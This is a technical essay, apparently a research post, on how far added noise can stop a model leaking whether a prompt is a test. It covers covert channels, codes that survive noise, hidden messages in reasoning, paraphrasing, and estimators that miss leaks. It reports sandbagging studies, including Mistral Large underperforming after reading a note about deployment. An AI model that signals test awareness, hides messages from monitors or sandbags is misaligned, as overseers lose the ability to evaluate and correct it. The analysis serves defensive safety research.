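In 2013 Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved a square-root law for how much information can pass undetected through a channel with Gaussian noise. Suppose a monitor also observes the channel through noise, and the sender and receiver share a secret. Over n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the monitor's detection performance as close to random guessing as desired. If the message grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the monitor almost certainly detects it or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

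The number of bits that can be hidden in n uses of the channel grows in proportion to √n, so 100 times as many uses allow about ten times as many hidden bits. The total has no upper limit, but the hidden rate per use falls towards zero. A monitor can therefore expect to catch a long message sent at a steady rate, but it may never detect a one-bit secret spread thinly over many uses.

### Noise in encrypted chatbot traffic

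Chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces as they generate them. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured how well an observer could use size and timing to identify conversations about a chosen topic. A perfect observer would score 100, and one who guessed would score about 50.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
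|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each piece | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 |

These figures are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was especially hard to protect. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most other models they tested. Fake packets lowered the score based on packet sizes from 90.0 to 72.1 for Grok 3 mini but did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Making the model's choice of tokens more random had no statistically significant effect.

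OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding. McDonald and Bar Or thought the padding probably made existing attacks impractical, but they had tested it only against particular classifiers, and their classifiers improved with more training data. *NetEcho* (2025) still found significant leakage in services that already had such defences. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* that varying the wording of prompts weakened the patterns that identify a model but did not remove them.

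Sun and Xiao measured how much random delay it takes to hide a different timing signal. AI providers often cache the processed form of a prompt, so a later request that starts with the same text gets a faster answer. If customers share a cache, the speed can reveal whether someone else recently sent that text. With Gaussian delays that had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, an observer was still about 99 percent accurate for texts of at least 1,024 tokens on an idle system. Reducing accuracy to 55 percent took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the timing difference they had to hide. The delays have to be this long because an observer can average the timing of several responses.

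Controlling when responses are sent can work better than adding noise. In tests reported in *Isonomy* (2026), adding random delays to only the faster responses left a detectable leak. Holding every response until a target time could reduce the leak to the level of measurement noise. Using the same target for every request added an average of 1.95 seconds, while setting each target to the response's predicted time without the shared cache added 0.17 seconds.

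Sun and Xiao proved that any benefit customers can observe from a shared cache is also a signal. If the allowed leakage about one cached text is ε, measured as total variation distance, and k other customers have sent or stored that text, the text can change what a customer observes by at most kε. At zero leakage, customers get no speed-up from each other's text. They also describe a design that achieves zero leakage on a single server, under strict assumptions about timing. It releases every response exactly when it would have arrived without sharing, so only the provider benefits from the saved computation.

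## What does noise do to a model that is trained with it?

The senders in covert-channel research were mostly fixed programs, but training changes a neural network. The network makes more errors when noise destroys useful information, so training favours weights that get more of that information through. This can create a leak that nobody intended. If knowing that a prompt is a test helps the model score well, training can strengthen that signal as it would any other useful one.

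In the 4,096-number example, suppose a test and a matching real request produce vectors a distance of 1 apart before training. With noise of standard deviation 54, a reader can correctly guess which is which 50.4 percent of the time. Training can move the vectors up to 128 apart, the maximum the clip allows, and at that distance the reader is right 88 percent of the time. Low leakage before training is therefore weak evidence of low leakage afterwards. The 88 percent limit depends only on the clip and the noise, so it holds both before and after training.

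A hard limit on the signal's length stops the model from enlarging it to overcome the noise, and cutting every noise-free path stops the model from bypassing the noise. If a noise-free path remains, training may even favour it, because noise doesn't disturb the gradients along it.

Neither a length limit nor a cut stops the model from repeating the same information across many numbers. Suppose the developers clip each number separately to between −1 and 1 and keep the noise at 54. A reader who sees one number can guess a one-bit secret with at most 50.7 percent accuracy, but if all 4,096 numbers carry the same bit, a reader who sees them all can again guess it with 88 percent accuracy. Training may not find good codes, though, since Shannon proved only that they exist.

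### Networks that learn to communicate through noise

Radio engineers have trained networks to find such codes on purpose. Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*, connected two networks through a simulated noisy radio link. The first turned an image into a signal, and the second reconstructed the image from the noisy signal. Training adjusted both networks to bring the reconstruction closer to the original, while the link stayed fixed.

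The first network always rescaled its output to the same total power, so it could not transmit at a higher power. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a similar final layer and explains that communication protocols limit power to avoid interfering with other transmissions.

With strong noise and little bandwidth, the learned system produced better images than the standard formats JPEG and JPEG2000, even though the comparison assumed that those formats had an error-correcting code that reached Shannon's limit. The network was still bound by that limit, but it made better use of the link because it also learned which details of the image to send. When the noise was stronger than in training, image quality fell gradually, whereas conventional digital transmission fails abruptly past a threshold. If a model learned a similar code for a secret, turning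 up the noise after training might weaken the code but not stop it from working.

A stricter test is to send random bits, which can't be compressed. *Turbo Autoencoder* (Jiang, Kannan and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to turn 100-bit messages into 300 numbers of limited power and to recover the messages from a noisy copy. Under strong noise, the learned code matched or beat the best hand-made codes, which took mathematicians decades to develop, but two of those codes did better when the noise was weaker.

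General-purpose networks did much worse. A fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, did worse than simply repeating the message. Convolutional networks, which process a message through a sliding window, fell far short of the best codes. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the networks' short memory and added a fixed shuffle of the message, borrowed from turbo codes, so that distant bits could affect the same part of the signal. They also had to train on at least 500 messages at a time to average out the noise. A transformer's attention already connects distant tokens, and large language models train on far bigger batches, so neither problem would necessarily be an obstacle for one.

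Unusual kinds of noise do not offer much protection either. Jiang and colleagues retrained their networks on noise with occasional extreme values and on noise that alternated between two strengths, and the learned code beat the standard turbo code in both cases. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial review, also reports that the learned code did better on non-Gaussian channels when the noise was strong.

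Elaborate codes matter mainly for long messages, such as the details of a hidden plan. A one-bit secret needs only two opposite vectors, which a much simpler network could learn to produce.

### What noise costs in usefulness

Adding noise to a model that has never trained with it can make its predictions much worse. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested this kind of noise as a defence for models split between a user's device and a server, adding it in each of the four layers on the device. They measured the share of the prompt's tokens that an attacker recovered and the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among. Lower perplexity is better. The results below are for clinical notes and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

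| Defence | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 68.7% | 21.4 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 26.7% | 4,222 |
| Learned bottleneck of 256 numbers | 53.7% | 60.1 |

The weaker noise left most of the prompt exposed, and the stronger noise made the model useless. The last row shows the design that Noorbakhsh and colleagues propose. After each of the four layers, it compresses each vector to 256 numbers and expands it again, with no added noise and no path around the compression. The paper's comparison of defences lists 51.0 percent for this design, but that figure matches the score of an attacker trained alongside the defence. A separately trained attacker recovered the 53.7 percent shown here, and 63.4 percent on airline reviews.

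Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tried to stop attackers from working out a prompt from the model's replies. Adding Gaussian noise inside the model's first layer protected prompts better than making its word choice more random. The setting they considered a reasonable balance between protection and performance still lowered the model's ordinary performance by about 8 percent on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

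Noise lowers a network's accuracy much less if the network can adapt to it. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) split an image classifier between a device and a server and added noise to what the device sent. The classifier sorts small colour images into ten classes. Without noise, it labels 92.7 percent of them correctly. All the figures below are for the same theoretical level of protection.

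| Where the noise enters | Accuracy with noise simply added | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| In the middle | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Near the end | 78.5% | 92.4% |

The adapted networks were trained with similar noise, compressed the vector before sending it, and had a training objective that rewarded a strong signal relative to the noise. The results don't separate the effects of these three changes. Adaptation did not always help. In a model that judges whether a film review is positive, adaptation raised accuracy from 50.8 to 82.8 percent when the noise entered early, but lowered it from 90.3 to 83.0 percent when the noise entered late.

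Training a model with noise helps it lose less accuracy because it learns to get useful information through the noise, but the same training can also teach it to get a secret through. Developers therefore cannot treat the accuracy of a model trained with noise and the leakage of one trained without it as evidence about the same system.

### Which readers the guarantees cover

The evidence from Ye and colleagues covers only the attackers they tested. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove a bound for every possible attack. If N prompts are equally likely and the vectors carry I bits about the prompt, the chance of recovering the whole prompt is at most

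(I + 1) / log₂ N

But they estimate I from the success of a trained attacker, so a better attacker could exceed their figure. They also prove a limit on I from the size of the bottleneck, but it is far too loose to help. The bottleneck's 256 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 4,096 bits per token, while identifying one of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15 bits.

Other work limits how accurately a reader can reconstruct the original input. Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, look for changes to the input that barely move the model's internal vector. If changing one input number by ε, perhaps along with others, moves the vector by a distance z, any unbiased estimate of that number has a variance of at least

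ε² / (exp(z²/σ²) − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The smaller z is, the harder it is for the reader to detect the change.

An unbiased estimate is right on average for every possible input, so it cannot use prior knowledge. For images of handwritten digits, noise that lowered classification accuracy from 97.9 to 95.1 percent gave a sizeable bound, but a reader who knows that nearly every pixel is black or white can remove much of the error by rounding. For small colour images, the noise lowered accuracy from 70 to 50 percent, and the bound came close to ruling out decent reconstructions. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the bounds were useless in practice, even though the noise lowered accuracy from 57 to 54 percent in one network and from 64 to 54 percent in another.

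The problem is starker with a one-bit secret. In the running example, suppose the secret's two values, 0 and 1, produce vectors 128 apart, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 128. A reader who knows that the secret must be 0 or 1 can guess it correctly 69 percent of the time. The secret looks safer under the formula, because an unbiased estimate has a typical error of at least 0.76, while always answering "one half" gives an error of only 0.5.

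Maeng and colleagues derive a bound that allows for prior knowledge. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the input alters the distribution of the noisy output. For Gaussian noise, the average Fisher information per input number is

F = ‖J‖² / (dσ²)

where d is the number of input numbers and ‖J‖² adds up the squared rates at which each output changes with each input. For unbiased readers, the average squared error is at least 1/F. For any reader, it is at least 1/(F̄ + K), where F̄ is the average of F over all inputs and K measures how much the reader could know in advance.

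On artificial data with a known K, an attacker who used prior knowledge broke the first bound but not the second. For real data, K has to be estimated, and the estimated bound failed in one test on images.

Even when this bound holds, it limits only how well the whole input can be reconstructed. It doesn't limit guesses about a single property of the input, which Maeng and colleagues leave to future work. In their experiments, with noise added in the middle of the adapted classifier, the server still named the right class 91.4 percent of the time, so by Fano's inequality the noisy vector must have carried at least 2.6 bits about the class. A network that can pass on which of ten classes an image belongs to could also pass on whether the image comes from a test.

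### Why noise cannot single out the secret

Developers would prefer to remove only the secret and keep everything else. Even with a perfect understanding of the model, they may be unable to, because the task may depend on features that are themselves evidence about the secret. Information theorists call the resulting trade-off the privacy funnel. If S is the secret and Y is what the task needs, the problem is to choose a noisy signal Z that

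minimises I(S; Z) while keeping I(Y; Z) ≥ r

where r is the amount of useful information to keep.

For example, suppose half of all prompts are tests, half ask the model to work in a practice environment, and 90 percent are either both or neither. If the model needs information about the environment and Z reveals it exactly, a reader of Z can guess whether a prompt is a test with 90 percent accuracy. If the developers add noise to the environment feature until the reader's accuracy falls to 51 percent, the model can also identify the environment only 51 percent of the time.

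A more elaborate design could use the secret to decide how to hide it, for example by blurring the feature more often when it would reveal the test. The best possible design of this kind would let the model identify the environment 61 percent of the time. If the two facts matched in only 55 percent of prompts, the figure would rise to 96 percent. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how closely the task and the secret overlap, and better engineering can't remove it.

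Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that when the whole prompt is secret, the transmitted vectors can carry no more information about the next token than about the prompt, so vectors that leak nothing are useless for predicting the next token. At their strongest setting, attackers still recovered 88 to 99 percent of common words but only 54 to 58 percent of the rest, which included names and medical terms. The bottleneck mostly lost details that take many bits to store. Whether a prompt is a test takes only one bit to store, so a narrow bottleneck might keep that fact if it helps the model's score.

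Deleting a concept directly does less damage than adding noise but protects against fewer readers. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes a model's internal vectors as little as possible while making the average vector the same for both values of the secret. This guarantees that a linear model, such as logistic regression, fitted to the changed vectors predicts the secret no better than one that ignores them. For a one-bit secret in the running example, LEACE removes a single direction and leaves the other 4,095 intact.

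More capable readers can still recover the secret. Suppose one number in the vector is always 0 in real use and is +1 or −1 at random in a test. Its average is 0 in both cases, so logistic regression can't use it to tell a test from real use. But a reader that checks whether the number is above one half is right 75 percent of the time, and a reader that squares it is always right. The later layers of a transformer can do either calculation. LEACE is also fitted to a sample of vectors, so its guarantee can fail on new kinds of input or after further training.

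### Noise as a diagnostic

Noise can also help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) added Gaussian noise to models' weights for this purpose. Random damage should rarely make a model perform much better unless it is sandbagging, in which case the noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the underlying skill.

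For each model, they raised the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were sandbagging. A simple classifier based on this ratio was 96.2 percent accurate on models it had not been trained on.

Most of the sandbagging models had instructions to answer wrongly, which makes the largest ratios hard to interpret. The model with a ratio of 10.3 can't have scored above 9.7 percent without noise, while random guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Noise that only stopped it from avoiding the right answers would have more than doubled its score.

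Other cases are more convincing. One model had been fine-tuned to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. Noise raised its score fivefold on GSM8K, where guessing rarely works, although that estimate is imprecise. Another model, Mistral Large, was told to do its best but found a note saying that nobody would deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. Its ratio was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note warned against doing badly.

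A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), reports that noise was generally not diagnostic of sandbagging in its test models, apart from possible signs in two cases. Noise also improved models that had received their password and so had no reason to hold back. The improvement depended on how much fine-tuning had lowered a model's performance, whether or not the loss was deliberate. Noise therefore seems to detect unused ability, but not why it went unused.

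This kind of noise also does not limit what a model can pass on. If noise does not raise a model's score, the model may be honest, or its way of holding back may be robust to damage. A model trained with noisy weights might well have learned that robustness, just as the radio networks learned codes that survive a noisy link.

### Narrow channels and dense tokens

Redwood Research notes that tight limits could also, in theory, make hidden messages in a model's reasoning more likely, because they give the model an incentive to pack more information into each token.

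Ordinary text has plenty of spare capacity for this. On legal documents, the undefended LLaMA-2 model had a perplexity of 10, so a typical token carried about 3.3 bits that the model could not predict from the earlier text, out of a maximum of 15. If developers add noise to the vectors and the cache but not to the tokens, training may lead the model to use the spare capacity. The text could then become harder to read, because efficiently coded messages look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

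Redwood Research points out that wide channels also carry a risk, because a model that produces thousands of tokens at once might learn to express itself in ways that people find hard to follow, even if every token is an ordinary word. It considers producing a sentence at a time acceptable and 10,000 tokens at a time concerning. It does not say which of the two effects is stronger, and its main definition of interpretable reasoning sets no limit on the number of bits.

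Paraphrasing adds noise to the wording alone, which can disturb hidden messages without narrowing the channel. After each reasoning step, a second system rewrites the text, keeping the meaning a human would see and scrambling everything else. This can moderately reduce performance in models that have not trained with it, and inference takes more compute because the model has to process the text again after it is rewritten. A model could also adapt to paraphrasing. Redwood Research notes that one could in principle train a system to encode arbitrary bits in the meaning of a text, so that they survive any faithful paraphrase.

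## How loose are variational bounds and other estimates of leakage?

A limit that depends only on the clip and the noise must hold for the worst encoding that training could find. A particular model may leak much less, and developers can try to measure how much. This is hard because mutual information depends on P(Z), the overall distribution of the noisy vector, which combines one bell curve for every possible input. Nobody can write down P(Z) for a real model. A variational bound replaces it with a chosen or fitted distribution Q, which makes the calculation possible but introduces an error.

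### Choosing a reference distribution

Mutual information is the average divergence from P(Z | x), the distribution of the noisy vector for one input x, to P(Z). Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm gives

I(X; Z) = E_x[KL(P(Z | x) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E_x is an average over inputs. The term after the minus sign can't be negative, so dropping it leaves an upper bound. That term is also exactly the bound's error, so the bound is tight when Q matches P(Z) and loose when it doesn't.

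In 2016 Alexander Alemi and colleagues used this bound in a training method called the variational information bottleneck. The method adds a multiple of the bound to the training loss, so the network learns to pass on less information about its input.

For Gaussian noise the divergence has a simple formula. If the clean signal is a number m, the noise has variance σ², and Q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², it is

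½ · [(m² + σ²)/s² − 1 + ln(s²/σ²)] nats

Suppose the signal is +4 for a test and −4 for real use, each equally likely, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The two bell curves barely overlap, so the noisy signal carries almost exactly 1 bit. The bound depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference distribution Q | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Two equal bell curves at +4 and −4 | 1.0 bit |
| Best single Gaussian (variance 17) | 2.0 bits |
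| Standard normal (variance 1) | 11.5 bits |

The best single Gaussian always has variance P + σ², where P is the signal's average power. Substituting that into the formula gives ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²), so Shannon's limit is a variational bound with this Gaussian as the reference, which is why it can overstate a leak. In the 4,096-number example with noise of 54, Shannon's limit is 1 bit, but a model that uses two opposite patterns sends only 0.60 bits.

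Clipping the vectors guarantees that the variational bound holds for untested inputs. If Q is the distribution of the noise alone, the divergence for an input is the squared length of its clean vector divided by 2σ². With vectors clipped to length 64 and a noise level of 54, the divergence is at most 1.01 bits for any input, practically the same as Shannon's limit. At a noise level of 1, this simpler choice of Q gives a bound of 2,955 bits, compared with Shannon's 2,048. Without clipping, an average over sampled inputs could miss the rare, enormous signals described earlier.

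The same bound works for text. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, trained models to write shorter chains of thought, using an ordinary language model as the reference. The less likely a token is under the reference model, the larger its penalty. They also show that a plain length penalty is equivalent to using a reference that assigns every token the same probability, so each token's penalty is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With mild compression, one 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 24 percent less and scored 1.5 points higher on average across five mathematics benchmarks.

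Shorter reasoning can still easily hold a one-bit secret. Suppose a chain of thought has 1,000 tokens, with an average surprisal of 2 bits per token under the reference distribution, and 1.5 of those bits come from the model's random sampling. The bound on what the text reveals about the prompt is then 1,000 × (2 − 1.5) = 500 bits.

### Bounding the whole input to protect one secret

Even a perfect reference leaves a large gap if the goal is to protect one fact about the input. When the secret S reaches the vector only through the input X,

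I(X; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z | S)

I(X; Z | S) is what the vector reveals about the input to a reader who already knows whether it is a test. It includes everything the model needs to answer the question. If a vector carries 20 bits about the question, no valid upper bound on I(X; Z) can be below 20 bits, even if the vector reveals nothing about whether the input is a test.

Developers could apply the variational bound directly to the secret by averaging the divergence from P(Z | S) to Q over the two values of S. But the distribution of vectors for all tests is a blend over every possible test, so it is about as hard to write down as P(Z). Matching each test with a similar real request, as in the Pufferfish example, avoids the blend, but the result depends on how close the matched vectors are.

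### What a successful probe proves

A lower bound is much easier to get, because any reader that extracts part of the secret provides one. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. David Barber and Felix Agakov described the general bound in 2003. If q(S | Z) is the probability that a probe assigns to the true value of the secret, then

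I(S; Z) ≥ H(S) + E[log q(S | Z)]

Suppose tests and real use are equally common and the probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The vector must then carry at least 0.85 bits about the secret. If the probe instead always gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the bound is zero. The bound falls below the true leakage by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, so a bound of zero can mean either that nothing leaks or that the probe is poor.

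MINE, a method from 2018, trains a network called a critic to score pairs of inputs and vectors. The critic, T, learns to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to shuffled ones, and the bound is

I(X; Z) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

InfoNCE, from the same year, trains a critic to pick which of K inputs produced a given vector. The bound is log K minus the critic's average loss, and since the loss can't be negative, the bound can't exceed log K. With 1,024 inputs in a batch, the bound is at most 10 bits, even if the vector carries thousands.

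None of these methods can certify secrecy, because a better critic might always raise the bound.

### How much can a sample show?

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the trouble with large leaks isn't specific to any one estimator. They considered every method that takes N samples and produces a lower bound that is valid at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the distribution. For any such method and at least 50 samples, the reported bound will, with probability at least 0.96, be no more than

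2 ln N + 5 nats

A million samples can therefore show at most about 47 bits. To show that a vector carries 2,048 bits, a method would need at least 10³⁰⁷ samples.

They also prove a related limit of ln N on estimates of the divergence between two distributions, p and q. Suppose a method is given p exactly and N samples from q. A decoy distribution draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. It gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence between p and the decoy is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, all N samples from the decoy come from q, and the method then can't distinguish the decoy from q. A method that rarely overstates the divergence for the decoy can therefore rarely give an estimate above ln N for q.

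The theorem contradicted a published claim that MINE converges with a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality that hid an exponential dependence on the size of the critic's scores.

For a one-bit secret, this ceiling is far too high to matter, and a few thousand samples can reveal a substantial leak. Failing to find a leak in those samples is much weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose a model marks only an unusual kind of test that makes up one input in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 inputs has a 74 percent chance of containing none of these tests, in which case no reader would find the leak.

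As a practical alternative for large amounts of information, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(Z) and H(Z | X) separately, by fitting a model to each distribution, and subtracting the second from the first. Each estimate is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference between them can be too high or too low.

### An upper bound that depends on a fitted model

CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, has a more reassuring name. It measures how much better an input predicts its own vector than it predicts the vectors of other inputs:

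CLUB = E_true[log p(z | x)] − E_shuffled[log p(z | x)]

This is a valid upper bound if p(z | x) is the true distribution of the vector for each input. Developers know that distribution exactly when they add Gaussian noise to a clean vector they can observe. The bound then equals the average squared distance between two randomly chosen clean vectors, divided by 2σ². It can be very loose. For the signal at +4 or −4, it is 23 bits, twice the figure from the standard normal reference.

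In most applications nobody knows p(z | x), so users fit a model to it, and CLUB's estimate is an upper bound only if the fit is good enough. If the fitted model captures nothing about how the vector depends on the input, it predicts true and shuffled pairs equally well, and CLUB gives zero however much information leaks.

The estimate of 0.47 bits for *GRIP* came from a fitted CLUB model, so it could be too low. The paper's author, Teng, suggests testing the estimator on mismatched questions and evidence, for which the estimate should fall towards zero. This would catch an estimator that reports information where there is none, but not one that misses real information.

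### Tests with known answers

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on data with known mutual information in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. In one experiment, they made 50,000 pairs of handwritten-digit images and linked the brightness of the two images in each pair by a controlled amount. The table gives the estimators' errors in nats.

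| True information | MINE | NWJ, a variant of MINE | MINDE-C, based on diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3 nats | 0.63 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| 5 nats | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 |

InfoNCE did not finish within the time limit. On artificial data with 128 nats of information, the diffusion method estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian data but only about 50 for uniform data, although the two sets of numbers being compared depended on each other in exactly the same way in both cases.

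Some estimators failed even when the true information was low. On 16-number summaries of small colour photographs, a second diffusion method was wrong by 4.06 nats when the true information was zero. Another method, based on the distances between neighbouring points, had an error equal to the true value at every setting, as it would if it always reported zero. An older method also based on these distances was almost perfect on the same data. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best everywhere, so a developer can't choose one reliably without knowing what kind of dependence to expect.

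Rounding also limits these estimates. When two numbers are almost perfectly correlated, a tiny error in the measured correlation greatly changes the estimated mutual information. An error of one part in a million, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, makes estimates above about 6.6 nats unreliable for a single pair of numbers.

Estimates are more reliable for small leaks with a simple structure. The critic-based methods stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the information was low. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds neural estimators reliable if the dependence involves only a few underlying dimensions, the critic is flexible enough to represent it, and there is enough data. Its estimates remained usable up to about 10 bits. A fixed marker for "this is a test" would involve few enough dimensions, but one whose form changed with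 every prompt might not.

### Why networks without noise give trivial answers

Even an exact value of the mutual information can be useless in a network without noise. A trained network usually computes the same vector each time it receives the same input. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) note in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that the mutual information between input and output is then infinite in Shannon's sense. If the inputs instead come from a finite list and each produces a different vector, the mutual information equals the entropy of the list, whatever the network has learned.

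For example, suppose a test and a real request produce vectors that differ by one billionth. Without noise, the vector carries a full bit about whether the request is a test, just as it would if the two vectors were 128 apart. With noise of standard deviation 1, the vector carries almost no information about this when the two are one billionth apart, but still carries the full bit when they are 128 apart.

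This problem led to a dispute over how deep networks learn. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks first fit their training data and then compress it, discarding information about the input. They had sorted activations into bins to get finite values. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that the compression appeared with activation functions that flatten out at both ends but mostly disappeared with the kind commonly used in modern networks. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues then ran networks with Gaussian noise at every unit, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. They concluded that the earlier measurements had mainly measured how tightly the activations clustered.

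Achille and colleagues ask how far the weights could move before the network did its task noticeably worse, and use the answer to define an effective amount of information in the activations. This measure can help explain what a network has learned. It doesn't limit what a later layer can read, because only noise in the running system can do that, and the network runs without this noise in its weights.

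### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information counts everything that an unlimited reader could recover. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure for limited readers, which they called usable information. Given a set V of allowed readers, such as all linear probes, the usable information about a fair one-bit secret is

I_V = 1 − min E[−log₂ q(S | Z)]

where the minimum is over the readers q in V. This is the Barber–Agakov bound for the best reader in the set. It equals the mutual information if V contains every possible reader, and is otherwise usually lower.

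Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can make a hidden fact easier to read. If a number is 0 in real use and +1 or −1 at random in a test, a linear probe has no usable information about whether it is seeing a test, but it has a full bit once a layer squares the number. In the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, the critic-based estimators failed completely on raw colour photographs but were almost perfect after a trained network had compressed the images. The compression couldn't add information about which images belonged together, but it made that information much easier to find.

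Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, show that a weak detection method can badly underestimate a real leak. They planted distinctive emails in a language model's training data, had the model generate 100,000 new emails, and tested whether the generated text revealed which emails they had planted. One method counted adjacent pairs of tokens. The other used a 12-billion-parameter language model trained on the generated text, and detected the planted emails far more successfully.

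A low value for usable information can still reassure developers if they know exactly what will process the information. If the later layers of a model stay fixed, developers can measure what those layers extract. The measurement no longer applies once further training changes those layers.

### Audits of differential privacy

In differential privacy, too, proofs give upper limits on ε and successful attacks give lower limits. Researchers call an attack used this way an audit. If an attacker detects a planted example in a fraction TPR of the runs that used it, and falsely reports it in a fraction FPR of the others, then ε is at least ln(TPR/FPR), provided that δ is negligible and the fractions are accurate. Estimating these fractions used to require training a model hundreds of times.

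Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to a single run. The auditor prepares many planted examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each flip. With δ = 0, the number of correct guesses can't be systematically higher than if each guess had been right independently with probability

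e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

If the auditor is right on 800 of 1,000 guesses, ε is at least 1.16 with 95 percent confidence. Even if all 1,000 guesses are right, the audit shows only that ε is at least 5.8. The highest lower bound that n guesses can establish is about ln(n/3), which grows with the logarithm of the sample size, much as in McAllester and Stratos's theorem.

In their main experiment, Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proved ε of 4 and found a lower bound of 1.8. Their auditor saw every intermediate version of the weights, and audits with less access usually find lower values. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda and colleagues (2025) found a lower bound of about 1 for a language model with the same proved ε, without seeing the intermediate weights. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used specially designed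 canaries to raise the lower bound from about 0.15 to 0.39 for image classifiers with a proved ε of 8.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of these results. Its audit fits one bell curve to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded ones, then calculates ε from the two curves. Earlier one-run audits reduced each canary's score to a guess of "included" or "excluded", which discarded information about how strong the evidence was.

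| Audit | What the attacker sees | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, image classifier | every training step | 4 | 1.8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, image classifier | every training step | 8 | 6.7 |
| Panda and colleagues, language model | the final model | 4 | about 1 |
| *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, image classifier | the final model | 8 | 0.39 |

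### Why audits fall short of proofs

Much of the gap comes from the attacker's limited view. The standard proof for training with noise assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update and can choose the most revealing example. Steinke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers with those powers came close to the proved limit. Someone who can only query the finished model may learn much less, but the proof doesn't account for that. For a proved ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) gives typical figures of about 1.3 for attackers who see only the final model and 2.2 for those who see the training.

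The statistical analysis also loses information. At a proved ε of 8, the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues gives an estimate of about 3.3, while the method of Agrawal and colleagues gives 6.7 on the same task. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run method isn't tight even for a plain Gaussian mechanism. However, the higher estimate relies on the additional assumption that the scores follow bell curves. Its exact model also requires that other training examples add nothing along the canary's direction and that the canary's gradient always reaches the clipping limit. If these assumptions fail badly, the estimate might not be a valid lower bound.

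Weak attacks explain some of the low values for language models. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, report that most attacks do no better than guessing once the comparison is fair. Some earlier attacks seemed to work because the texts included in training were older than the excluded ones, so the attacker could recognise the period. Rossi and colleagues avoid this by using random strings that occur in training data, such as file checksums. An auditor can generate any number of new strings of the same kind and test whether the model assigns higher probability to the original ones.

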